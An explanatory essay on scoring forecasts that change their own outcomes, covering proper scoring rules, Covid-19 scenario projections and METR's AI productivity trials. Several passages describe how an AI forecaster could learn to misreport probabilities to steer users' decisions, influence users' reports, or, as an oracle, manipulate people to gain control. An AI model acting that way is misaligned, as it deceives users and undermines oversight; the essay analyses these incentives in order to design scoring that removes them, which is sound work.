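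Training on past events removes the immediate incentive to steer the outcome, since no report can change what has already happened. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* builds on one such method, Future-as-Label, in which a model makes forecasts using only evidence from before a cutoff date and learns from what happened afterwards. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that a model trained this way might still steer outcomes once people act on its forecasts. For example, it might have learned to search for the report with the best expected score, and that search could then account for the report's own effects.

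Even a forecaster who doesn't want to influence the outcome needs a fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it. There is none when the officials act on any warning above 50%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasts can still always meet a weaker standard of accuracy, however they influence events. This standard, called outcome indistinguishability, requires that a set of statistical tests be unable to tell the predicted outcomes from the real ones.

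A weaker standard can help. Suppose a forecaster tosses a coin each season to choose between publishing 50% and 51%. The officials act in half the seasons, so outbreaks happen in the other half, and the average forecast is very close to the actual rate. But each forecast is badly wrong, and anyone who knows the officials' rule can tell which seasons will have an outbreak.

### Why conditional forecasts don't remove the incentive

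Conditional forecasts can make a correct answer possible, but Boeken and colleagues show that the forecaster may still score better by giving a different answer. They adapt an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm that can be described as a choice between two projects.

A company will fund whichever project has the higher forecast chance of success. Project A would succeed 50% of the time and project B 25% of the time. If the forecaster reports these figures, the company funds A, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the company funds B, and the expected loss falls to 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19.

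The forecaster gains by talking the company out of the better project, and nobody will see anything wrong in the record. The forecast for project B was correct, and nobody can check the forecast for project A because the company never funded it.

In a medical example from Hudson, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the unit asks for a single number, the best-scoring answer is exactly 70%, the closest the forecaster can get to 90% without triggering the care. If the unit asks for two conditional forecasts and chooses the option with the lower risk, the forecaster can truthfully say 90% without extra care and falsely say 95% with it. The unit then withholds the care, and the forecaster's loss is 0.09, compared with 0.16 for honest forecasts.

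In these examples the forecaster lies only about the action not taken. Boeken and colleagues show that a forecaster can also lower their loss by lying about the action people do take. Suppose a foundation funds a risky project if its forecast chance of success is at least 20%, and otherwise funds a safer project that would succeed 50% of the time. The risky project's true chance is 10%. If the forecaster is honest, the foundation funds the safer project and the forecaster's loss is 0.25. If the forecaster says 20%, the foundation funds the risky project and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.10, of which 0.09 is unavoidable and 0.01 comes from the lie.

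Their impossibility theorem generalises this to any ordinary scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which a slightly wrong forecast of a predictable event can beat a perfect forecast of an unpredictable one. For every such rule, some audience response makes a wrong conditional forecast score better than the correct one, even though the conditions are well chosen. So choosing another rule of the same type can't fix the problem. The theorem doesn't show that most audiences respond this way, and someone who knows how the audience decides may be able to do better.

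### What it costs to make honesty pay

One remedy is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the user. Suppose the company values a success at 1 and a failure at 0, and pays the forecaster the same amounts. The forecaster then wants the company to choose the better project. But a forecaster who says 90% for A and 10% for B would earn just as much as an honest one, since the company would fund A either way.

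Boeken and colleagues therefore add a proper score, scaled so that it never outweighs the difference in value between any two actions. Here that difference is 0.25, so the company could add 0.2 × (1 − Brier score). The honest forecaster then expects 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, while one who steers the company to B expects about 0.41.

To use this method, the company has to know at least roughly the smallest difference in value between its options before it sees the forecast. It also has to put a number on everything it cares about, which Hudson notes is a well-known hard problem in making AI systems safe. If the payment depends on the user's report of how things went, a capable AI system might find it easier to influence the report than to give good advice.

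Another remedy is to remove the part of the score that rewards predictability. Suppose a forecaster says 50% and the event then happens in 3 of 10 similar cases. The average Brier score is 0.25. The observed rate is 0.3, so the unavoidable part is about 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. That estimate tends to be slightly low in a small sample, and multiplying it by 10/9 corrects it to 0.233. Subtracting it from 0.25 leaves 0.017. Boeken and colleagues write the same calculation as

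(0.3 − 0.5)² − 0.21/9 = 0.04 − 0.023 = 0.017.

On average, this method measures only the forecaster's error. In the first bank example, a forecaster who says 0% would get 0.01 on average and an honest one would get zero, so steering the outcome no longer improves the forecaster's score.

The 9 in the formula is the number of cases minus one. With a single case the formula divides by zero, because one outcome gives no information about how much outcomes vary. The method therefore needs at least two outcomes for every condition that occurs, from independent cases with the same underlying chance. A hospital with thousands of similar patients could use the method, but it can't score a one-off event such as the arrival of a particular AI milestone.

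A score based on two outcomes is still very noisy. If the forecaster correctly gives a 50% chance, the score is 0.25 when the two outcomes match and −0.25 when they differ. It averages out to zero, the correct value, only over many repetitions.

The user can also choose partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the action taken, as Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011. If the company funds its preferred project 90% of the time and the other 10%, it multiplies the Brier score by 10 whenever it funds the less favoured project. This extra weight exactly offsets the rarity of that choice, so the expected score is the sum of the losses on both projects, whichever one the company prefers. The forecaster's expected loss is 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44 with honest forecasts and 0.34 + 0.19 = 0.53 if they say 20% for project A.

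This requires the company to sometimes fund the worse project on purpose. That may be tolerable for research grants, but a hospital can't withhold a treatment at random to keep its forecaster honest. Hudson adds that people often don't know the exact probability that they would choose each option. Making the bad choices very rare doesn't help much, because an AI system would then need enormous amounts of training data to learn from them.

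Hudson proposes having forecasters compete. Each gets their own score minus the average of the others' scores, so the results always sum to zero. A forecaster no longer gains by making the event more predictable, because that improves everyone's score equally. Suppose two forecasters assess the company's projects and the company averages their forecasts. If one is honest and the other says 20% for project A, the average for A is 35%, still above the 25% for B. The company funds A, and the dishonest forecaster loses to the honest one by 0.09. Hudson proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only this type of competition rewards honesty whatever the user's preferences are.

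The proof assumes that all the forecasters have the same information. Suppose one of them knows nothing and always says 50%, which gives a loss of 0.25 whatever happens. If the better-informed forecaster is honest, the company funds A and the two tie. If it instead says 20% for A, the averages become 35% for A and 37.5% for B, so the company funds B and the better-informed forecaster wins by about 0.06. Using two copies of the same AI model would reduce this problem, since they would have mostly the same information.

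Hudson also tested the idea on small neural networks that advised a simulated user choosing among eight actions. With ordinary training, the networks became more accurate about whichever action the user took, because they steered the user towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all the actions fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With competitive training, accuracy and results both kept rising. Competitive training also reduced steering in networks that had already learned to steer. The simulated world was very simple, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how well it would work with large AI systems and real decisions.

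A prediction market gets some of the same benefit by spreading influence among many traders. In the model used by Oesterheld and colleagues, the market forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports, and each trader gets a proper score. A trader with little money can barely move the forecast, so they earn the most by reporting how likely the outcome is given the market forecast's effect on it. If every trader is this small, the market forecast is close to a fixed point.

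In the first bank example, a single forecaster would say 0%. With 100 equal traders, the market settles at about 32.9%, and the true chance is then 33.1%. This assumes that all the traders know how the public will react and that each reports only once. One very rich trader could still profit from steering. If there are several fixed points, as in the newspaper example, the market may not settle on the best one.

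Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies a forecaster who may be audited, with larger lies more likely to be caught. Suppose an event has a 70% chance if the forecaster reports 70%, and any other report moves the chance 30% of the way from 70% towards that report. With no audit, the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 85%. If the expected audit penalty equals the square of the gap between the report and 70%, the best report is about 74%. If the penalty is five times as large, the best report is about 71%.

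Chan proves that no penalty, however large, makes the forecaster's best report equal the true chance, except when that chance is 0%, 50% or 100%. This is because the expected penalty for a tiny lie is almost zero, while the gain from steering the outcome grows in proportion to the lie.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee and auditing them, instead of scoring their forecasts. The forecaster can then affect their pay only by avoiding the audit penalty, so they do best by being honest. But the auditor needs an independent way to judge what the forecaster should have said. Chan also acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm.

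The last remedy is to score only forecasts that nobody has read. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes this for an *oracle*, a powerful AI system that can only answer questions but might use its answers to manipulate people into giving it more control. A random mechanism occasionally hides an answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores that answer once the outcome is known. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read. It can gain nothing by influencing readers, so its best strategy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer.

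Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would make 6 with no forecast makes 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. The correct published forecast for this company would have been 10.5, but training did not reward the network for giving it.

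A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can still be useful, since someone deciding whether to respond to a danger may want to know what to expect without a response. But the organisation has to go without some of the forecasts it wanted, and it can't replace a hidden answer by asking another oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then have to forecast how people react to the second one's answer. The same difficulty arises in any field with many public forecasters. If an organisation hid one forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, people would still react to the others.

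## Covid-19 projections that depended on the public response

Epidemiologists publish projections so that people will act on them, which means they can't keep the projections secret to make scoring fair. Report 9, released by a team at Imperial College London on 16 March 2020, projected that without strict measures to suppress the epidemic, Covid-19 patients would need far more intensive care beds than Britain had. The government dropped its milder strategy and adopted almost all of the team's recommended measures within days.

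*Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) describes how the report may have changed the epidemic. Two days after first discussing it, the government's scientific advisers stopped offering a choice of measures and called for schools to close immediately, and ministers changed policy. People may also have cut their contacts after seeing the figures, though this is more speculative. People in many places did reduce contacts before governments told them to, but they could have been reacting to other news.

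Some critics later called such models too pessimistic, because fewer people fell ill and died than the projections had implied. But the highest projections assumed no strict measures, so the outcome under strict measures can't refute them. The criticism may still have done harm. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that it contributed to the government's reluctance to order a short lockdown in autumn 2020, when its advisers were calling for one.

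### Four scenarios per round

Epidemiologists call a conditional forecast a *scenario projection*. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) explains that modellers usually don't estimate the probability that the conditions will hold. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a collaboration between academic teams and public health agencies that began in December 2020, has produced nearly 1.8 million projections. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) covers the 14 rounds released between February 2021 and November 2022.

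In each round the organisers specified four scenarios, usually by choosing two factors and two levels of each. In the sixth round, for example, the factors were how many people would get vaccinated and how easily the Delta variant would spread. Between four and nine teams then projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths under every scenario, for individual states and the whole country, 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

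Each team gave a range of outcomes, and the Hub combined the ranges by averaging the teams' probabilities. If one team expects 1,000 to 2,000 admissions and another expects 5,000 to 6,000, the combined projection gives weight to both possibilities. Averaging the ends of the ranges would give 3,000 to 4,000, which neither team expects. From the fourth round on, the Hub also left out the most extreme probabilities at each value.

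Some projections probably influenced which scenario came about. The fourteenth and fifteenth rounds directly informed the decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022, and their scenarios differed partly in booster uptake.

### Scoring in two steps

Howerton and colleagues first checked the scenarios' assumptions. They found usable data for 19 of the 28 factors. For 14 of those, the true value fell between the scenarios' low and high levels, or did so in at least half of the weeks if the levels varied by week. New variants were a bigger problem, and the team stopped scoring a round once a variant its scenarios had not anticipated made up more than half of national infections. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. By this test, scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, with a median of 16. The Hub cancelled one other round before release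 because Omicron had already made its assumptions obsolete.

For the remaining weeks, the evaluators picked the scenario whose assumptions came closest to the data. Where they had no data on a factor, they kept both of its levels. They scored only the selected *scenario-weeks* (one scenario in one week), which made up 31% of the total.

They used the *weighted interval score*, for which lower is better. For a 95% interval, the score is

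width of the interval + 40 × the distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

If a team gives a 95% interval of 5,000 to 9,000 admissions and the outcome is 8,000, the score is the interval's width, 4,000. If the outcome is 9,500, the score adds a penalty of 40 for each of the 500 admissions above the interval, for a total of 24,000. The 40 is 2 divided by the 5% chance of a miss, so intervals that should miss more often carry a smaller penalty. The full score is a proper scoring rule that takes a weighted average of the scores for 11 intervals and the error of the median.

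The combined projection scored best in 19 of 42 comparisons, one for each outcome in each round, more often than any single model. It ranked in the top three in 39. Its 95% intervals contained 79% of outcomes for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths, compared with 40 to 42% for the typical single model. About 21% of outcomes fell outside the combined intervals, rather than the intended 5%, though Howerton and colleagues describe the combined figures as near the target.

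The combined projection scored 39 to 58% better than a naive forecast that numbers would stay the same. It scored 41% worse for admissions and 104% worse for deaths than four-week-ahead forecasts that other teams updated every week. Those forecasts used more recent data for most of the period. The Hub correctly projected only 24% of increases.

Public behaviour may explain some of the variation in accuracy between rounds. The Hub missed the timing and size of the Delta wave in 2021, although its assumptions about how easily Delta spread were about right. Howerton and colleagues say the likely reasons include vaccine protection fading unexpectedly fast and people changing their behaviour when cases fell in early summer. The Hub did much better in the first Omicron wave, when behaviour was relatively stable.

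If the models had been accurate and the evaluators had picked the right scenarios, the projections that passed the first step should have scored best. They did in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the rest, projections with less realistic assumptions did better, so some of the Hub's successes were probably luck.

### How a good model can look bad

Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, show how this can happen by splitting the gap between projection and outcome into two parts:

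projection − outcome = (projection − outcome if the scenario had happened) + (outcome if the scenario had happened − actual outcome).

The first part is the model's error and the second is the scenario's.

Suppose a health department asks how many people will need hospital care next winter if 40% or 60% of adults get a booster. Model A projects 12,000 admissions at 40% and 8,000 at 60%. Newspapers print the higher figure, which alarms readers, and 70% of adults get the booster. There are 5,500 admissions. Model B had projected 5,600 for the 60% scenario, which is close to the actual number but well below the 7,700 admissions there would have been if 60% had got the booster.

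| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Projection for 60% uptake | 8,000 | 5,600 |
| Actual admissions, at 70% uptake | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Apparent error | +2,500 | +100 |
| Admissions if uptake had been 60% | 7,700 | 7,700 |
| Model's error | +300 | −2,100 |
| Scenario's error | +2,200 | +2,200 |

Model A is the better model, but its projection looks 45% too high because its scenario never happened. Model B looks accurate because its own error almost exactly cancels the error from the scenario.

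In real life nobody observes the 7,700, so evaluators have to estimate it. If uptake differed across many regions, evaluators can work out how admissions vary with uptake and use that to estimate admissions at 60%. Alternatively, each team can rerun its model with each region's actual uptake, and the evaluators can estimate how the model's error changes with uptake.

Howerton and Lessler tested these methods on simulated epidemics in 50 places, where they knew the true errors. Scoring only the closest scenario, as the Hub's evaluators had done, gave biased results. The other two methods were more accurate. Rerunning the models recovered the true spread of errors in 14 of 20 comparisons, and estimating the missing outcomes did so in 10. Howerton and Lessler still prefer to estimate the missing outcomes in most cases, because a team that reruns its model already knows what happened and may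 be tempted to use it. The test was easier for all the methods than a real epidemic would be, since the data were perfect and the models had roughly the right structure.

Rerunning a model is a fairer test if the outcome is withheld from it. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) describes an epidemic model that uses language models to simulate how people respond. The researchers gave it the policies that a government adopted in autumn 2020, but not the later hospital admissions, and ran it from 13 starting dates. It reproduced the main turning points, including the fall in admissions after a national lockdown, but its forecasts four weeks ahead tended to overstate that fall. The language models may have learned about the 2020 epidemic from their training text, so withholding the admissions data may not fully hide the outcome.

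Public reactions to a projection can violate the rerun method's assumption that uptake is unrelated to the model's error. If a model exaggerates the danger in some regions and people there get more boosters as a result, the regions with high uptake will also have large errors. Evaluators could then mistake an effect of publishing the projection for a weakness of the model at high uptake.

### Forecasting only a few weeks ahead

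Another approach is to forecast over a period too short for policy and behaviour to change the result much. Most people who will test positive next week have already caught the virus, and deaths follow infections by several weeks. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021), 13 teams forecast weekly cases and deaths for ten weeks in autumn 2020. The organisers published their scoring rules four days before the forecasts began. A team that skipped a forecast received the worst score any other team got for it, so teams could not gain by avoiding difficult weeks.

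The table shows average weighted interval scores for Germany. The simple forecast is that next week's number will be the same as last week's.

| Outcome | Weeks ahead | Simple forecast | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1 | 12,998 | 8,094 |
| Cases | 2 | 25,543 | 25,017 |
| Deaths | 1 | 263 | 135 |
| Deaths | 2 | 510 | 216 |

The simple forecast always predicts no change. For cases, the combined forecast was 38% better than the simple forecast one week ahead but only 2% better two weeks ahead. For deaths, it was still much better two weeks ahead, and some models beat the simple forecast even four weeks ahead. The simple forecast did well on cases partly because German numbers happened to level off during a partial lockdown. Many models adjusted only once the change appeared in the data. A forecast that averaged the judgements of experts and volunteers did well just after such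 changes, since people can take account of a new policy straight away.

Most of the models assumed that policies would stay the same, which often turned out to be wrong. Their case forecasts more than about two weeks ahead were therefore scenario projections. The organisers stopped showing those forecasts by default on their website.

Public reactions affect short-range forecasts less, but those forecasts are also less useful for decisions that take months to have an effect. A hospital can use a two-week forecast to arrange staff, but an agency deciding in summer whether to offer boosters needs to know about the winter, which is why the Hub made long projections.

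### What the scores miss

Real conditions never match a scenario exactly, so evaluators have to decide how close the match must be before they score a projection. If they accept loose matches, they count errors in the scenarios against the models, but if they require close ones, they may have no projections left to score.

Evaluators who decide afterwards which scenarios matched events have some choice over which projections to score. Howerton and colleagues limited this problem by comparing the scenarios' assumptions with data rather than looking for the best scores. But they acknowledge that choosing afterwards can "tip the scales" in favour of scenario projections, because teams can cover several possible futures while an ordinary forecaster gets only one attempt. Howerton and Lessler recommend fixing the evaluation plan when the scenarios are designed.

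The evaluation left 69% of the Hub's scenario-weeks unscored, including some that mattered for decisions. The first round included a scenario with no vaccination to show how much difference vaccination would make, though nobody expected that scenario to happen because the vaccine had already been approved. Nobody can check that difference by scoring only the scenario that occurred.

In *Ensemble2*, Bay, St-Onge and colleagues (2024) combine all the scenarios into one forecast instead of picking one, and they found the combined forecast well calibrated overall. Runge and colleagues point out that this requires scenarios that cover the main uncertainties and a probability for each scenario. But publishing the combined forecast may change those probabilities.

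The public response was one of the hardest assumptions to check. The Hub's early scenarios specified how closely people would follow measures such as distancing, but the evaluators found no data detailed enough to show how closely people did. They therefore treated all the assumed levels of compliance as equally realistic, and some of what they counted as model error may have come from wrong assumptions about behaviour.

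### Applying the method to AI

Forecasters of AI progress can separate the two errors in the same way. For example, a forecaster could project one benchmark score for 2028 if training compute doubles each year and another if it triples. In 2028, evaluators could look up the actual growth, have the forecaster rerun the forecasting model with that figure, and report separately how wrong the growth assumptions and the model were. This works only if the assumptions are measurable. "No deliberate slowdown" is as hard to check as compliance with distancing unless the forecaster says what would count as a slowdown, such as a law that limits the size of training runs. Forecasters could also say in advance which surprises would make a scenario void, as a new variant did for the Hub. Otherwise they could blame any miss on an unforeseen breakthrough.

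The statistical part of the method is harder to transfer to AI forecasts. The Hub's evaluators struggled to separate the two errors even with dozens of states, three outcomes and hundreds of weeks. Each AI milestone is first reached only once, and there is no set of comparable worlds, some with a slowdown and some without, from which to estimate what would otherwise have happened. In a detailed scenario such as *AI 2027*, which describes very rapid AI progress, many assumptions also change together. The method suits repeated outcomes better, such as how quickly firms in different countries adopt AI, although firms in one country may copy those in another.

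Short-range forecasts of AI are possible where developers have already made the main decisions. A new law would probably have little effect for some months on the abilities of systems already in training or the computing power of data centres under construction, so a forecaster might predict either. That could be a longer window than the two weeks available for Covid-19 cases. But officials who must decide whether to regulate AI years ahead need forecasts for the period their decisions could affect.

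## A productivity experiment that lost its comparison group

Epidemiologists had to estimate how many people would have fallen ill in scenarios that never happened. A randomised trial avoids that problem by applying a treatment to some people or tasks and using the rest as a comparison group. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran such a trial of AI coding tools in early 2025. When METR repeated it later that year, many programmers didn't want to work without AI, even for pay.

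### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 open-source developers. On average, the developers had five years' experience on their project, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

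Because the developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't pick different work depending on whether they could use AI. Earlier studies often counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done, for instance by writing longer code.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to forecast the result. Everyone expected AI to save a lot of time.

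| | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The developers forecast the length of each task fairly well, but they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect, even after weeks of using it. Becker and colleagues list this over-optimism as one of five likely causes of the slowdown, presumably because it led developers to keep using AI where it didn't help. If so, their forecast was partly self-defeating. The other likely causes were the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size, unreliable AI output and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying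 the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code.

METR paid the outside experts for accuracy. They forecast the ratio between task times with and without AI, and most were offered

$50 × (1 − (true ratio − forecast ratio)²), but never less than zero.

Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the floor at zero makes the rule improper. Suppose an expert thinks the ratio is equally likely to be 1 or 4. Without the floor, the best forecast would be the average, 2.5. With the floor, a forecast of 2.5 misses by 1.5 either way and earns nothing, while a forecast of 1 earns $50 half the time. The floor matters only to experts who think they could miss by more than 1, so it probably distorted few forecasts.

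Despite that flaw, this was an unusually fair test of forecasts about AI. The experts predicted a number before METR measured it, and their forecasts had no obvious way to influence the result.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks. By then many were using *agents* such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out whole tasks instead of suggesting lines of code.

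The developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published these figures but warned that they were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect. Even so, people online presented the 18% as a new finding, according to the blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026).

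METR (2026) explains that a growing share of developers refused to do half of their work without AI, so the trial was missing the people who expected the most from AI. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

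METR made this worse by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI. METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main cause, but pay and expectations changed together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

Some developers also abandoned tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. It was hard to measure how long a task took when a developer started an agent on it and worked on something else while the agent ran.

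### How withheld tasks hide an effect

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves 12 minutes on each of seven tasks and cuts the other three to 24 minutes each. With AI, all ten take 13.8 hours instead of 20, a saving of 31%. If the developer withholds the three tasks that AI speeds up most, METR sees only the other seven, on which the saving is 10%.

Now suppose that a better model can do six of the ten tasks in 24 minutes, and the developer withholds all six.

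| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand, all ten tasks | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Time with AI, all ten tasks | 13.8 hours | 9.6 hours |
| True saving | 31% | 52% |
| Tasks submitted to the trial | 7 | 4 |
| Measured saving | 10% | 10% |

AI has become much more useful, but the measured effect hasn't changed. The coin flip still makes a fair comparison among the submitted tasks, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work. Adding more developers who behave the same way would only make the 10% estimate more precise.

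METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for this reason. It adds that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, though the missing developers may be the heaviest users of AI.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate the size of the bias. AI saved about 6% of the time over the whole sample, and 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those with the largest gains in the data, which raised the estimated saving to about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large saving and stresses that no calculation can truly correct for data nobody collected. In the invented example, a researcher could not learn from the seven submitted tasks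 that AI saved 80% on the other three.

### Scoring a forecast about a world without AI

A forecast that AI will cut task times by 30% compares how long tasks take with AI to how long they would take without it. Once most people use AI, we can observe only the first in ordinary work, so deploying AI affects the measurement itself.

The developers also kept the tasks they expected AI to help with most out of the trial, so it could not test their most optimistic forecasts.

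This also makes comparisons between forecasters unfair. In the invented example, suppose one forecaster predicts the true saving of 31% and another predicts 10%. Scored against the trial's result, the second is exactly right and the first is 21 points too high. Forecasters who expect to be scored this way do better by predicting the biased measurement than by predicting AI's real effect.

People's ability to work without AI is changing too. *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers who now depend on AI are slower without it than engineers were before it existed, and gives the hypothetical example of a task that took 8 hours in 2024 and now takes 20. If the task takes 4 hours with AI, the saving is 50% compared with 2024 but 80% compared with an engineer who gives up AI today. The 50% measures how much AI has added since 2024, and the 80% measures how much people would lose if it disappeared. Forecasters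 have to specify which one they mean. Comparing against today's engineers exaggerates what AI has added, while withheld tasks make it look smaller, and nobody knows how far the two biases cancel out.

"Without AI" also needs a definition. In the 2025 trial, developers working without AI could not use autocomplete based on language models, but they could use search engines, some of which rely on AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, all of whom had run trials of AI assistance in fields such as biosecurity, education and programming. Their comparison groups ranged from people with basic internet search to people with access to human experts. Participants can also cheat by using AI, which is much easier to get than an experimental drug. METR found three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings from its first trial.

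The gain from AI also depends on which tasks are measured. In METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) and the accompanying paper by Cunningham and Whitfill, *Formal Uplift* (2026), the gain is typically smallest on the tasks people did before AI and largest on the tasks they do now. The gain in the value of their work lies in between. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken 20 by hand. AI made that task 20 times as fast, but the researcher would never have spent 20 hours on the chart, so the value of their work has grown by much less than a factor of 20.

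### Replacing the comparison group

METR listed several other ways to measure AI's effect, including shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI. This would reduce the bias from withheld tasks, but a few intense days may not represent months of normal work. METR also expects trials to become more expensive as working without AI takes more effort. If a task takes 20 hours without AI, one observation costs $3,000 at the original rate.

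Researchers could also choose the tasks themselves, so that participants can't withhold the ones that AI does best. Participants can still refuse to take part, and the result applies only to the chosen tasks. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest sharing libraries of tasks to spread the cost, and restricting laptops or blocking websites to prevent cheating.

Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to join, since they might lose AI for the whole trial. An effect would also be harder to detect. METR's trials compared each developer's work with AI to the same person's work without it. If half of the developers worked only with AI, a few unusually fast people in that half could make AI look useful.

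Companies adopt AI at different times, which already creates some comparison groups. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from 718 firms to compare changes at firms that had adopted AI coding tools with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them. Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. With agents, reviewing the code became a bottleneck. This method doesn't require volunteers to give up AI, and it measures whole firms instead of single tasks. But it works only while some firms have yet to adopt the tools, and early adopters may differ from other firms in other ways.

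Other observational studies have no comparison group and use an AI model to estimate one. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), Amy Deng analysed 5,305 records of seven METR staff members working with Claude Code. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time people actually spent gave time savings of a factor of about 1.5 to 13. Deng believes the true gain is substantially lower. The research group Epoch AI used a similar method to estimate the engineering effort behind OpenAI's Codex, and explains that the result is an upper limit because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. METR also lacked a better comparison when it assessed research speed at Anthropic, so it drew on company data, staff surveys and interviews,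 as Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Questionnaires are cheaper, but respondents have to imagine how they would have worked without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. METR has reason to doubt these estimates, because developers in its 2025 trial had overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. Seven survey respondents also gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain in value. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

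METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR suspects they adjusted their answers because they knew about the 2025 result. The adjustment may have made their answers more accurate, but it also means that a published measurement can change later answers to the same question.

The survey also roughly indicates what it would cost to bring back a comparison group. The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence, partly because the question was hypothetical and the salaries were estimates, and suggests a better version in which some respondents actually lose AI for a month. Researchers could then compare their work with that of people who kept it, though the people who agree might again be those who value AI least.

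METR also plans to keep testing AI agents working alone, which needs no human comparison group, but these tests don't measure how much time people save. METR's *Notes* reports that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

### Comparing one AI model with another

In November 2026 METR published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot that didn't ask anyone to work without AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The fixed task was to speed up a program that gives an AI model additional training, and participants had eight hours of working time. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

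Researchers could link several such trials together. If the next model were 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5 on the same task, it would be about 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6. A forecaster could predict each figure in advance and be scored fairly, because both groups exist. But the chain starts at Opus 4.6, so it can't show how much faster people are than they would be without AI.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes the same kind of comparison and estimates that testing each new model on about 50 tasks would cost around $10,000. It warns that AI companies train new models on exactly the tasks that engineers do now, so a trial using those tasks may exaggerate the gain in everyday work. Developers may also come to dislike working with an old model as much as they now dislike working without AI, and researchers would then have to replace the comparison model regularly.

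## Forecasting AI progress when AI does the research

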